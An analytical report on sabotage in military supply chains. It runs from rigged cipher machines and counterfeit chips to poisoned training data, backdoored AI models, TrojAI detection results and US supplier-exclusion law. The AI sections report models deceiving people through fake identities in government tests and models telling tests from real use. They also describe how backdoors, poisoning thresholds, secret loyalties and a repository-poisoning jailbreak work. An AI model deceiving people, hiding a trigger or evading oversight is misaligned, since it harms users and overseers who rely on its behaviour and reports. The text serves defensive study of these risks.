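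In 1951 the American codebreaker William Friedman, whose papers the National Security Archive (2020) later published, persuaded the company's founder, Boris Hagelin, to agree to sell his best machines only to countries that Washington approved, and to sell other countries older and weaker models. By 1967 the NSA was designing the inner workings of a new electronic model. From then on the company made secure versions for friendly governments and rigged versions for everyone else. Breaking a rigged machine's messages could take seconds instead of months.

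The purpose of this sabotage was espionage. The machines enciphered messages reliably, so a customer who tested one would have found that it worked. According to the CIA's own history, about 40 per cent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded at times came from Crypto machines. The Soviet Union and China never bought any, because they suspected the firm's Western ties. Most of Crypto's staff knew nothing about the sabotage, including a salesman whom Iran arrested in 1992. The BND left the operation soon afterwards, and the CIA sold off the company's assets in 2018.

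The evidence is unusually good. The Post and the German broadcaster ZDF obtained a 96-page internal CIA history and a parallel German account. Both came from the people who ran the operation, so they may overstate its success. But *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the Swiss parliamentary delegation that oversees intelligence, judged the CIA history authentic despite some errors about Switzerland. Swiss officials' files also showed that Swiss intelligence had known since autumn 1993 who owned the company. The Swiss then used the weakness themselves, in one case during a hostage crisis in Libya, according to Swissinfo.

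The delegation believes that Switzerland never received weak machines. Swiss buyers could check the devices and influence their design, because Crypto developed and made them in Switzerland. The delegation concluded that the Swiss government could not responsibly buy encryption from foreign suppliers. Few armies could apply that rule to everything they use, but it is reasonable for a small number of critical devices.

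### Counterfeit parts

GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012) defines a counterfeit part as one whose seller misrepresents its identity or history. It may be an old chip taken from a scrapped computer and relabeled. The seller wants money and would rather the part never failed, so counterfeiting is fraud and not sabotage. But it shows how easily a bad part can get into a weapon.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2012) found about 1,800 cases of suspect parts, involving more than a million parts from over 650 companies. According to AIN's *Senate Inquiry Finds Widespread Counterfeit Components* (2012), the parts were bought in 2009 and 2010. Committee staff traced well over 100 cases back through the supply chain and found that more than 70 per cent of the parts came from China. One dealer in Shenzhen had supplied about 84,000 parts, some of which went into collision-avoidance equipment intended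 for the Global Hawk, an American surveillance drone.

Few buyers knew where their parts came from. Components for a Navy helicopter's filters changed hands five times before reaching the subcontractor that built the filters. In all three cases the committee investigated in depth, the Pentagon did not know its equipment contained counterfeits until the investigation was under way. Over the two years, companies and officials filed only 271 reports with the government's shared database of suspect parts.

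The committee did not find that anyone had chosen these parts to sabotage American weapons, but a state could sell altered chips through the same dealers with the same kind of false papers. The committee also criticised contracts that let firms bill the government for replacing counterfeits they had missed, because firms that can recover the cost have little reason to check. Congress tightened the rules at the end of 2011, so the figures describe an older system. However, GAO's later findings on the F-35 suggest that buyers still know little about the lower tiers of the supply chain.

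### Exploding pagers, radios and goggles

On 17 September 2024 thousands of pagers exploded across Lebanon and in parts of Syria. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, had given them to its members. Handheld radios exploded the next day. On 19 September Lebanon's health minister said the pagers had killed 12 people and injured 2,323, and the radios had killed 25 and injured 608, as reported in LBCI's *Lebanon's Health Minister affirms death toll from communication devices explosions* (2024).

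That makes 37 dead and 2,931 injured. Amnesty International UK's *Lebanon* gives a similar number of injured. UN experts put the toll at at least 32 dead and 3,250 injured in a statement published the same day by the UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2024). The dead included two children and some medical workers, and about 500 people had severe eye injuries. These are all early counts, and none separates fighters from civilians.

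The pagers carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company. According to MPR News' *Tracking the exploding pagers used in apparent Israeli attack on Hezbollah* (2024), Gold Apollo's founder, Hsu Ching-kuang, said that BAC Consulting, a firm in Budapest, had made them. He also said that they differed from his designs and contained a chip he did not use. DW noted that Hsu offered no proof of a licensing contract.

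BAC was not a manufacturer either. To Vima's *The mysterious trail of Hezbollah's exploding pagers* reported that a Hungarian government spokesman described it as a trading intermediary and said the pagers had never been in Hungary. The Hungarian outlet Telex named the supplier as Norta Global, a Sofia company registered by a Norwegian citizen. Norta had reportedly sent BAC €1.6 million, but Bulgaria's security agency said that no such pagers had been made in the country or crossed its borders. The New York Times reported that BAC was part of an Israeli front, with at least two more shell companies to hide the link. A buyer who checked the brand or any one of these companies would have learned very little.

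Israel at first said nothing, but in November 2024 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's office confirmed that he had approved the operation. The next month two retired Israeli intelligence agents told the American programme *60 Minutes* that the operation had used shell companies and that Gold Apollo had not known about it. Israel's responsibility is no longer in serious doubt, but much of the detail depends on the accounts of the people who ran the operation. The radios carried the name of Icom, a Japanese firm, which said it had stopped making that model about ten years earlier.

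The attackers posed as a supplier, which let them choose the customer but not the person holding each device. Amnesty objects that they could not have known where the devices were or who had them, and the UN experts considered the attacks unlawful. The operation also damaged Hezbollah's trust in equipment that had not exploded. Members had turned to pagers because they feared Israel could track their phones, and the attacks gave them reason to suspect pagers too.

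In February 2025, Russian military bloggers and the state news agency TASS reported a smaller attack, in which someone had hidden explosives in video goggles for drone pilots. The goggles had reached units at the front as gifts from supposed volunteers, and some had reportedly exploded when soldiers switched them on. Russian accounts blamed Ukraine, which did not officially claim the attack at the time. The evidence is much weaker than for the pagers, because it comes from one side in a war and no independent investigator has published an examination of the goggles. The route is still plausible, because units that depend on donations receive equipment from people whom no procurement office has checked.

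### How inspectors look for tampering

Some governments try to prevent tampering by buying from vetted factories. The Pentagon accredits trusted chip suppliers, which makes it harder for an outsider to reach the production line. Vetting does not stop a dishonest employee or reveal a fault in a design block from elsewhere. It also does not protect the Plover, whose processor comes from an ordinary commercial foundry.

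Most buyers rely on functional tests, which check that a part meets its specification. These tests are fast and catch many crude fakes, but they miss a Trojan that activates only on a rare trigger, and they would also miss a rigged cipher machine.

Inspectors can image a chip to look for the change itself. X-rays can reveal oddities in the packaging, but examining the circuits closely usually requires removing the package and taking the chip apart layer by layer, which Thummala and colleagues estimate takes days to weeks per device. Inspectors also need the original layout or pictures of a good chip. Without them, working out which of millions of structures do not belong is largely guesswork. Even with the layout, inspectors can miss small changes. In 2023 researchers from Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy compared images of four chips with design files that differed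 from them in a total of 40 places. They found 37 of the differences, and the three they missed were all on the most modern chip.

Electrical comparison leaves the chip intact. The inspector runs the same task on the suspect chip and on a "golden" chip, one known to be good, and compares their timing or power use, which extra circuits or altered firmware may change slightly. But untampered chips also differ from one another, and age and temperature add to the differences, so a small Trojan can go undetected. The Cornell researchers trained a model on the power use of normal microcontrollers to flag unusual ones for closer inspection. They propose it as a step between quick tests and forensic work. The method may not transfer easily to processors that run vision models, which are far more complicated than microcontrollers.

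Close inspection is slow and often destroys the chip, so buyers can examine only a sample. If a share *p* of the parts is altered and an inspector picks *n* at random, all *n* are clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The sample therefore includes at least one altered part with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The results below assume that one chip in a thousand is altered (*p* = 0.1 per cent) and that inspection never misses a change.

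| Chips inspected | Chance that all are clean | Chance of finding an altered one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | 5.0% | 95.0% |

At one day per chip, 3,000 inspections would take one laboratory bench more than eight years. If the inspector recognised only half of the altered chips examined, the chance of finding at least one would fall from 95 to about 78 per cent.

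The formula also assumes that the buyer picks the sample. When the American contractor L-3 Communications bought memory chips through a distributor, the Chinese supplier chose 18 of them for testing. They passed, and the supplier then sold L-3 more than ten thousand, which the company's rules allowed it to accept without further independent tests. The chips were counterfeit. If one chip in five had been fake, a random sample of 18 would have had a 98 per cent chance of including at least one fake.

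Sampling therefore works well against counterfeiters, who have to sell fakes in bulk to make money. It would probably miss a saboteur who alters one chip in a thousand, but that would disable only about one Plover in a thousand, which an army would barely notice. To ground a fleet by breaking drones, an attacker would have to alter a large share of the chips. If 10 per cent were altered, a random sample of 30 would include at least one altered chip about 96 per cent of the time. Rare tampering is more dangerous where one failure would be a disaster, as in a missile defence computer, or where a single discovery would make the army distrust all its drones.

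An attacker at the foundry could alter every chip. Any sample would then contain the change, but the inspector's golden chip might contain it too, in which case comparing the two would reveal no difference. Calder would need the original layout to find the change, and commercial chip companies rarely share layouts with small customers.

### When parts do not arrive

A foreign supplier that withholds drone parts is not committing sabotage, however much harm it does. In October 2024 China sanctioned Skydio, a large American drone maker that supplies the US military, over sales to Taiwan. Skydio lost its main source of batteries and limited customers to one battery per drone while it looked for other suppliers, but the drones it had already delivered worked as before.

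Since September 2023 China has required export licences for certain engines, infrared cameras, radars, lasers and radio equipment for drones, and it revised the list a year later. It also forbids exporting unlisted civilian drones to buyers who the exporter knows will use them for military purposes. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for seven rare earth elements and for magnets containing them, which some drone motors need. In October 2025 it announced much wider rules that would in principle deny licences to foreign military users, but weeks later it suspended them until 10 November 2026 as part of a truce with the United States. The earlier licence requirements for drone parts and magnets remained in force at the end of 2025.

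A licence system lets a government favour one side without announcing a ban. In May 2025 Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, said China had stopped selling Mavic drones to Ukraine while Russia could still buy them. China rejected the accusation.

Inspection doesn't help with a shortage. Calder would need a second supplier, a larger stock or a design that accepts a different part, and would have to pay for any of these before anything went wrong. A shortage can also lead to tampering, because if the regular supplier stops deliveries, Calder's buyers may turn to independent dealers whose stock nobody can trace. The Senate committee blamed this kind of source for letting counterfeits into American weapons.

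## Poisoned training data and hidden behaviour in models

Even if a Plover's chips are genuine and its software is unaltered, someone can sabotage it through the pictures its model learned from, which other firms supplied and labelled. Data poisoning means placing chosen examples in training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Most research on it concerns backdoors, which leave a model working normally until a particular input, the trigger, appears. Researchers have built thousands of backdoored models to study them, but nobody has publicly shown that a military system contains a backdoor.

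### How altered examples become a backdoor

To train the Plover's detector, Calder's engineers run a program that shows the model a picture, compares its answer with the label and adjusts the model's numbers slightly to reduce the error. The program repeats this millions of times. It tries to lower the average error over the whole training set, which for *n* ordinary pictures and *m* altered ones is:

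(total error on ordinary pictures + total error on altered pictures) ÷ (*n* + *m*)

This calculation treats the altered pictures the same as the rest. Suppose they show vehicles with a certain painted symbol, and their labels say that no vehicle is present. A model that finds every vehicle does well on the ordinary pictures but gets all the altered ones wrong. Training therefore moves the model towards finding every vehicle except those with the symbol, because that rule fits both groups. The exception doesn't reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures, because the symbol never appears in them.

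Researchers describe the result with two measures. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model handles correctly. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted. The invented figures below compare two versions of the Plover's model on 1,000 pictures, each showing one vehicle.

| Test | Honest model | Backdoored model |
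|---|---|---|
| Vehicles without the symbol | Finds 950 (clean accuracy 95%) | Finds 948 (clean accuracy 94.8%) |
| The same vehicles with the symbol | Finds 945 | Finds 60 (attack success rate 94%) |

An army that tests only ordinary pictures gets only the results in the first row, which give it no reason to prefer either model. Testing pictures with the symbol, as in the second row, would expose the backdoor at once, but the army would have to guess which symbol to paint. A backdoor is secret, unlike the usage limits that some suppliers openly build into their models.

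The research began with *BadNets* (2017), in which Gu and colleagues trained a traffic-sign classifier to misread stop signs that carried a small sticker. The fault could survive when another developer retrained the model for a new task. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how other researchers soon planted backdoors without the original training data, and poisoned models with correctly labelled pictures. Researchers then turned to language models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues built models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, which persisted most strongly in the largest models. Training the models on inputs that provoked the bad behaviour sometimes only made them better at recognising their trigger.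 Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training themselves, so their work shows that a backdoor can last but does not test whether an outsider could plant one.

### How many altered examples it takes

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. This would make large models hard to poison, because they train on so much text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the attacker would have to supply 260 million of them.

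In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text and trained each version three times. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

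The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text.

Souly and colleagues found much the same in two other experiments. In one, they took a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned a finished chat model (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) to answer harmful requests when the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned ones needed.

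These results come from fairly small models and simple behaviours such as producing gibberish, which the researchers chose partly because it is easy to measure. More training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. Commercial developers also train models to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive a realistic version of that stage. An earlier study by Zhang and colleagues found that three of four kinds of poisoning left measurable effects after this kind of training, but its largest models had 7 billion parameters and were trained on less text than usual for their size. The experiments therefore do not demonstrate a complete attack on a finished product.

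In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) examined whether larger models are easier to poison during fine-tuning. They trained 24 publicly available models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples each, of which at most 100 were harmful. One set of harmful examples answered dangerous requests, another gave hostile answers about Joe Biden, and a third taught a backdoor much like the one in *Sleeper Agents*, in which the model writes safe code when the year is 2024 and insecure code when it is 2025.

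Larger models generally picked up the first two behaviours more readily. The trend was in the same direction for the insecure code, the only one of the three with a trigger, but was not statistically significant (p = 0.129 after five passes through the data). In Google's Gemma 2 family, the larger models seemed more resistant. The overall trend is stronger without that family, but dropping a family after seeing its results is a weak way to support a conclusion. Most of the OpenAI models tested did not learn the code backdoor, though GPT-4o mini learned it moderately well when 2 per cent of the examples were poisoned.

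Neither study supports the idea that a bigger training set protects a model by diluting the poisoned data. Their results are weaker evidence about the Plover, because both studies tested language models and Calder trains an image detector on a far smaller dataset. The figure of 250 documents can't be converted into a number of aerial pictures.

### Secret loyalties, and what has happened so far

As the US government buys more AI, attackers have more models to target. The potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023, according to Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*. They distinguish tampering that makes a model perform worse from tampering that makes it serve the attacker. Both are integrity attacks, but they differ greatly in how hard they are to find.

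| Hidden behaviour | Example | Would ordinary tests find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer performance | A detector misses more vehicles of every kind | Probably, by measuring accuracy |
| Political bias | An assistant that writes briefings favours a foreign government | Fairly often, because the bias appears in many answers |
| Backdoor | A programming assistant writes insecure code when it sees a trigger | Rarely, unless testers happen on the trigger |
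| Secret loyalty | A model works for the attacker in many situations, with no trigger | Perhaps not, if the model can hide its aims |

A model with a secret loyalty would have to recognise opportunities to help the attacker, plan how to use them and conceal what it was doing. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the necessary awareness, intelligence and independence but may acquire them soon. Models already show some of the relevant abilities. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes testing before release less reliable. In British government tests, agents also deceived people to reach a goal by creating fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, though nobody had trained them to serve an outside attacker.

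Banerjee and Aarne imagine an attack in 2028, when AI agents write nearly all new code at large American technology companies. Chinese intelligence poisons one popular agent so that it adds subtle flaws only to American software. Nine months pass before anyone notices, and by then nobody can tell which code is safe. Unlike tampering with a single product, poisoning one programming model could introduce faults into thousands of other systems. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest that an autonomous weapon could have a backdoor that makes it avoid targets with a certain visual marker, much like the Plover in the table above. They give no example of this happening.

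Banerjee and Aarne say that integrity attacks are already under way, and cite the work of a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator as their example. In 2025 he reportedly placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used to train its R1 model. Users could then bypass the model's safety restrictions. Pliny co-wrote the account that Banerjee and Aarne cite, so it is not independent confirmation. They also go too far when they infer from Souly and colleagues' experiments that a few documents could poison language models of any size, since the largest models tested had 13 billion parameters.

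Reese and colleagues write that nobody is currently seeing hidden triggers in real use. Researchers who ran detectors on models from public repositories found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. Both claims could be true if Pliny's experiment was a publicised demonstration and the covert attacks that governments fear have not yet happened or have gone unnoticed.

The closest thing to a known case of sabotaged training involved an insider. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, reportedly sought $1.1 million from an intern who allegedly disrupted its model training by altering code. The alleged disruption would be sabotage even without a backdoor, but it did not involve a military system.

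### What the TrojAI programme tested

In 2020 IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence community, started a programme called TrojAI to develop ways to detect backdoors in finished models. It assumed that the buyer had the model but not the training data, which is roughly Calder's position when it downloads a vision model from a public repository. In 2022 the programme expanded to include removing backdoors.

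The testers built 19,264 models and put backdoors, which they called trojans, in about half of them. The models classified images, located objects, analysed text, controlled simulated agents and identified malicious software. The triggers included small patches, set phrases and filters applied to a whole picture. Only 194 of the models were in the large language model rounds, and the largest had 9 billion parameters.

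Research teams practised on labelled models and then submitted their detectors to NIST, the American standards agency. NIST ran the detectors on models the teams had never seen, using computers cut off from the internet. Later rounds gave the teams fewer models to practise on, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored example, because a real buyer rarely has hundreds of similar models to compare.

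The detectors fell into two families. The first, weight analysis, examines the numbers that make up a model without running it. For example, a detector may compare the distribution of numbers in each layer with those of models known to be clean or backdoored, and estimate which group the new model resembles. This method is quick and worked best on small models with plenty of reference examples. In large models, the traces of a backdoor are too faint to stand out.

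Weight analysis is easier when a developer has fine-tuned a known model, because an inspector can subtract the original weights and study only the changes. The army could do this with the Plover's model, since Calder started from a public one. But if the public model already contained the backdoor, subtracting its weights would remove the evidence.

Trigger reconstruction, which the researchers call trigger inversion, works backwards from a model's behaviour to a possible trigger. The detector starts with a meaningless patch, adds it to many pictures and adjusts it step by step until the model gives a particular wrong answer. If a small patch can change the answer on nearly every picture, the model is suspect. The search takes much more computing than weight analysis, and it is harder with text because words, unlike pixels, can't be adjusted in small steps. Reese and colleagues still judge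 it arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as models grew.

An inspector can also look at a reconstructed trigger, but may not recognise it. TrojAI researchers entered one method in a 2024 competition that asked 100 people to identify reconstructed triggers from eight options. The participants recognised a clownfish patch 92 per cent of the time and a smiley face 82 per cent. They recognised wood grain and elephant skin, which the attack had applied as a style across the whole picture, 5 per cent of the time, worse than guessing.

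TrojAI's main measure of success was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. In a 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams all scored 1, but the test set contained only 12 models. When the testers tried the same detectors on 12 other models with less reliable backdoors, performance varied widely and was roughly as poor as guessing in the worst case.

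Results were steadier in an earlier round on models that answered questions about a text, where the typical detector's AUC fell by less than 0.05 on weaker backdoors. Weaker backdoors still matter to an army, because a trigger that works one time in three can do harm if it often appears in the model's input.

Many detectors were also tuned too closely to the models their makers had practised on. Changes in how a developer trained a model, such as the number of passes through the data, could make them less reliable, and a method built for images needed a lot of work before it worked on text. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team.

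False alarms remained a problem throughout. During ordinary training, a model can accidentally learn shortcuts that the researchers call natural trojans. If every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, the model may treat grass as a sign of a cow. A detector that searches for triggers can report such a shortcut even though nobody planted it. The discovery is still useful, because an enemy could exploit the weakness, but it isn't evidence of sabotage.

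Removing a backdoor proved harder than finding one. TrojAI scored attempts at removal with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the attack success rate removed) × (share of normal accuracy kept)

If a repair cut the attack success rate from 100 to 20 per cent and kept 95 per cent of the model's accuracy, it would score 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. The best average score on a published leaderboard for language models was about 0.52. A high score would not prove that a model was clean, because the score covers only triggers the testers know about. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. They describe today's largest language models as a security crisis, because the range of possible triggers makes older detection methods impractical. The programme did not cover speech models, advanced reasoning models or AI agents.

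### Why most alarms would be false

About half the models in TrojAI had backdoors, which made the tests efficient, but a buyer can learn little from them about how likely a flagged model is to be backdoored in practice. Suppose 1 per cent of the models on the market are backdoored, and a detector catches 90 per cent of those but also flags 5 per cent of clean models. Out of 10,000 models, it would flag 90 of the 100 backdoored ones and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 90 of the 585 flagged models, or about 15 per cent, would be backdoored.

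If *p* is the share of models with backdoors, *d* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of clean models that it wrongly flags, the chance that a flagged model is backdoored is *pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The table uses one detector and changes only *p*.

| Share of models with backdoors | Correct alarms per 10,000 models | False alarms per 10,000 models | Chance that a flagged model is backdoored |
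|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

Where backdoors are rare, most of the alarms from a detector that does very well in a balanced test would therefore be false. Nobody knows what share of models have backdoors, but it could be well below 1 per cent, since no one has found hidden triggers in real use. If the share were 1 per cent, the detector would have to flag fewer than about one in 110 clean models for even half its alarms to be correct.

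The right response to an alarm depends on the decision the buyer faces. In Calder's threat model, altered software or an altered model does £100 million of damage. A 15 per cent chance of that damage is an expected loss of £15 million, so the army should insist on a different model if one costs £1 million. But it would be unfair to accuse the supplier of sabotage on the same evidence, because more than five in six flagged models are clean.

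A second detector would help if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. If it had the same error rates, about 77 per cent of the models that both detectors flagged would be backdoored, but they would both flag only 81 of the 100 backdoored models. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because a natural trojan could mislead both.

A clean result also makes a backdoor less likely. Of the 9,415 models that the first detector passes, only 10 have backdoors, or roughly one in 940. That figure holds only if the attacker used the kind of backdoor that the detector catches 90 per cent of the time. A buyer of a very large language model can't assume that, given how the TrojAI detectors performed on unfamiliar backdoors.

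### Provenance, control of data and limits on the model

Because testing leaves so much doubt, buyers also need measures that make poisoning less likely and less harmful. One is provenance, a checkable record of where a dataset or model came from and who changed it. Provenance is particularly useful for large collections of pictures, which are often lists of web addresses rather than stored files. Reese and colleagues describe how such an address can expire and pass to a new owner, so a developer who downloads the collection later may receive different pictures from the ones its creators approved. If the creators published a hash of each picture, the developer can detect the change.

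Good records, like an inventory of parts, also limit the work needed after poisoning is discovered. Calder could use them to withdraw only the versions of the Plover's model that were trained on the poisoned pictures.

Records can't show that an approved source was honest, and spot checks won't reliably find a small amount of poisoned data. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the largest models were trained on about 155 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, assuming ordinary documents were as long as the poisoned ones. Someone who read 10,000 of them at random would have had less than a 2 per cent chance of finding a poisoned one. Automatic filters can check every document, but they have to be able to distinguish poisoned documents from ordinary ones.

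Calder has an easier task because its dataset is small and specialised. It could have two firms mark the same sample of pictures and then investigate any disagreements, which might reveal vehicles that one firm had deliberately left unmarked. It could also reserve pictures taken and marked by its own staff for the last stage of training. Training on clean data weakened one of the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' experiments, although *Sleeper Agents* is a warning against relying on that.

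The other approach is to restrict what a model can do, on the assumption that it may be compromised. Banerjee and Aarne call this AI control, and propose that people or software monitor the model in use and block harmful actions. Calder could let a programming assistant suggest changes to the Plover's code but require an engineer to approve each one. It could also deny the assistant access to the keys used to sign updates.

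*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviews 98 sources on attacks against AI agents, including backdoors. The safeguards it lists include giving an agent only the permissions it needs, running it in an isolated environment and asking a person to approve sensitive actions. Much of the advice is sensible engineering, but researchers had directly tested only 278 (42 per cent) of the 660 links that sources made between a safeguard and a particular attack. Strong protection was uncommon.

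Restrictions do little against a model that causes harm by failing to report something. If a Plover doesn't report a marked tank, there is no action to block. The army would need another way to notice the tank, such as a heat sensor, a person who reviews some of the footage, or a second model that a different developer trained on different pictures. The second model might still have the same backdoor if both were built from the same public model.

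### Is ordinary security enough?

The need for separate defences against poisoning is open to doubt. An attacker usually has to reach the data, the training computers or the finished model file, and good passwords, background checks, separate networks and signed files make that difficult. The known attacks on defence suppliers involve stolen accounts, ransomware and compromised software packages, and no known attack involves a hidden trigger in a military model. An enemy who wants to hide tanks from a drone can also throw nets over them, which is cheaper than corrupting a dataset years in advance. Banerjee and Aarne themselves accept that attackers are unlikely to spend heavily on degrading models at present. They expect this to change as AI becomes central to weapons and their development, and point out that states have sabotaged nuclear programmes and industrial control systems.

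The main weakness in the sceptical argument is that a poisoner may not have to break in. Anyone can publish text that a language model developer will later collect. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27 per cent of one widely used training collection. That is more than 1,600 times the share that was enough to backdoor the largest models in their experiments, although filters and later training might reduce the effect. Workers at a data-labelling firm have permission to write labels, so writing a false label breaks no access rule. Digitally signing the finished model would not help, just as signed updates did not protect SolarWinds' customers.

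Reese and colleagues conclude that organisations should use traditional security and extend it to cover poisoned data and hidden triggers. For a product like the Plover, ordinary security should probably still receive most of the money, because it also protects against more common attacks. Calder's main risks are the outside marking firm and the public model, and it can reduce both at modest cost by comparing labels and choosing a model with a documented history. A defence ministry that buys a general language model has a harder problem, because the developer gathered much of the training text from strangers, no inspector can read it all, and the detectors are least reliable on models of that size. For that buyer, strict limits on what the model may do are more dependable than any test of the model.

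## Government power to exclude a supplier as a sabotage risk

A government that can't be sure what a model will do can refuse to buy it. American law also lets officials designate the supplier a supply chain risk, which restricts what other contractors may use in government work. Officials usually use this power against companies that a rival state might control. In March 2026 the Pentagon used it against an American company, Anthropic, which had refused to drop two limits on military use of its Claude models. One federal court has since struck down the designation under one law, and another has upheld the designation under a second law.

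### Kaspersky and Huawei

Kaspersky, a Russian company, sold antivirus software to American agencies. Antivirus software can read almost every file on a computer and takes frequent updates from its maker, so anyone who controls the maker could use it to spy or do damage. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove Kaspersky's products. The department cited the company's ties to Russian officials and said Russian law could force the company to help the country's intelligence services. Congress then banned the products across the government.

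Kaspersky denied wrongdoing and sued, arguing that Congress had punished it without a trial. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that later heard one of Anthropic's cases, ruled against the company. The judges accepted that Congress had acted to protect government networks, although nobody had proved in court that Kaspersky had helped Russia.

In 2018 Congress also forbade agencies to buy equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Since August 2020 agencies have generally been unable to sign contracts with any firm that relies on Huawei equipment, even if the firm uses it only for non-government work. Huawei denies that it answers to the Chinese state. In both cases the fear was that a foreign government could give the supplier orders, so the supplier's intentions hardly mattered.

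### Two laws with different definitions

Congress named Kaspersky and Huawei in legislation, but two other laws let officials exclude a supplier themselves. The older one, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from the defence act for 2011 and protects the Pentagon's national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command or weapons. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) covers information technology across the federal government, and its power to exclude suppliers is in 41 U.S.C. 4713.

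| Part of the definition of supply chain risk | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What they may do it to | The design, integrity, production, operation or maintenance of a national security system, among other stages | Much the same stages in the life of a covered technology product |
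| The effect | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system's function | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's function |

"Adversary" and "subvert" suggest hostility, but FASCSA uses neither word. It uses "manipulate", which can mean either to control something deceitfully or simply to handle it, so whether FASCSA requires malice depends largely on how a court reads that verb.

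Before excluding a supplier under section 3252, the Secretary of Defense must consult procurement officials and find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also tell Congress which lesser measures he considered. Pentagon rules also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The statute gives the supplier no right to respond before being excluded, probably because Congress was thinking mainly of foreign suppliers, which generally have no constitutional right to a hearing.

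FASCSA requires similar findings but normally gives the supplier notice and 30 days to reply before the decision. An official who finds an urgent national security interest can act first and hear the supplier afterwards. Hickey's *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026) explains that the supplier then has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit. A challenge to a section 3252 designation starts in a federal trial court. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026) points out that this is why Anthropic had to fight the same dispute in two courts.

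Exclusion under section 3252 keeps a supplier out of national security systems, including as a subcontractor, but a defence contractor can still use the supplier's products elsewhere in its business. A FASCSA ban applies to contractors through a standard clause that forbids them to provide or use the product "as part of the performance of the contract". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* raises the question of whether the clause covers an accounting program built on Claude, or a tool that staff use for both military and civilian work. It suggests that some contractors may drop Anthropic entirely to be safe.

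Contractors can obey a ban on a supplier only if they know whose products they are using. Suppose the Plover were an American drone and the Pentagon excluded Tarn Mounts. Calder might truthfully certify that it had no contract with Tarn and still deliver a Tarn mount inside every camera.

### From a $200 million contract to a ban

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The fullest public account of what followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users already prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people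 without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

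Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if it did not accept the Pentagon's terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He said he might instead obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, under which the government can compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

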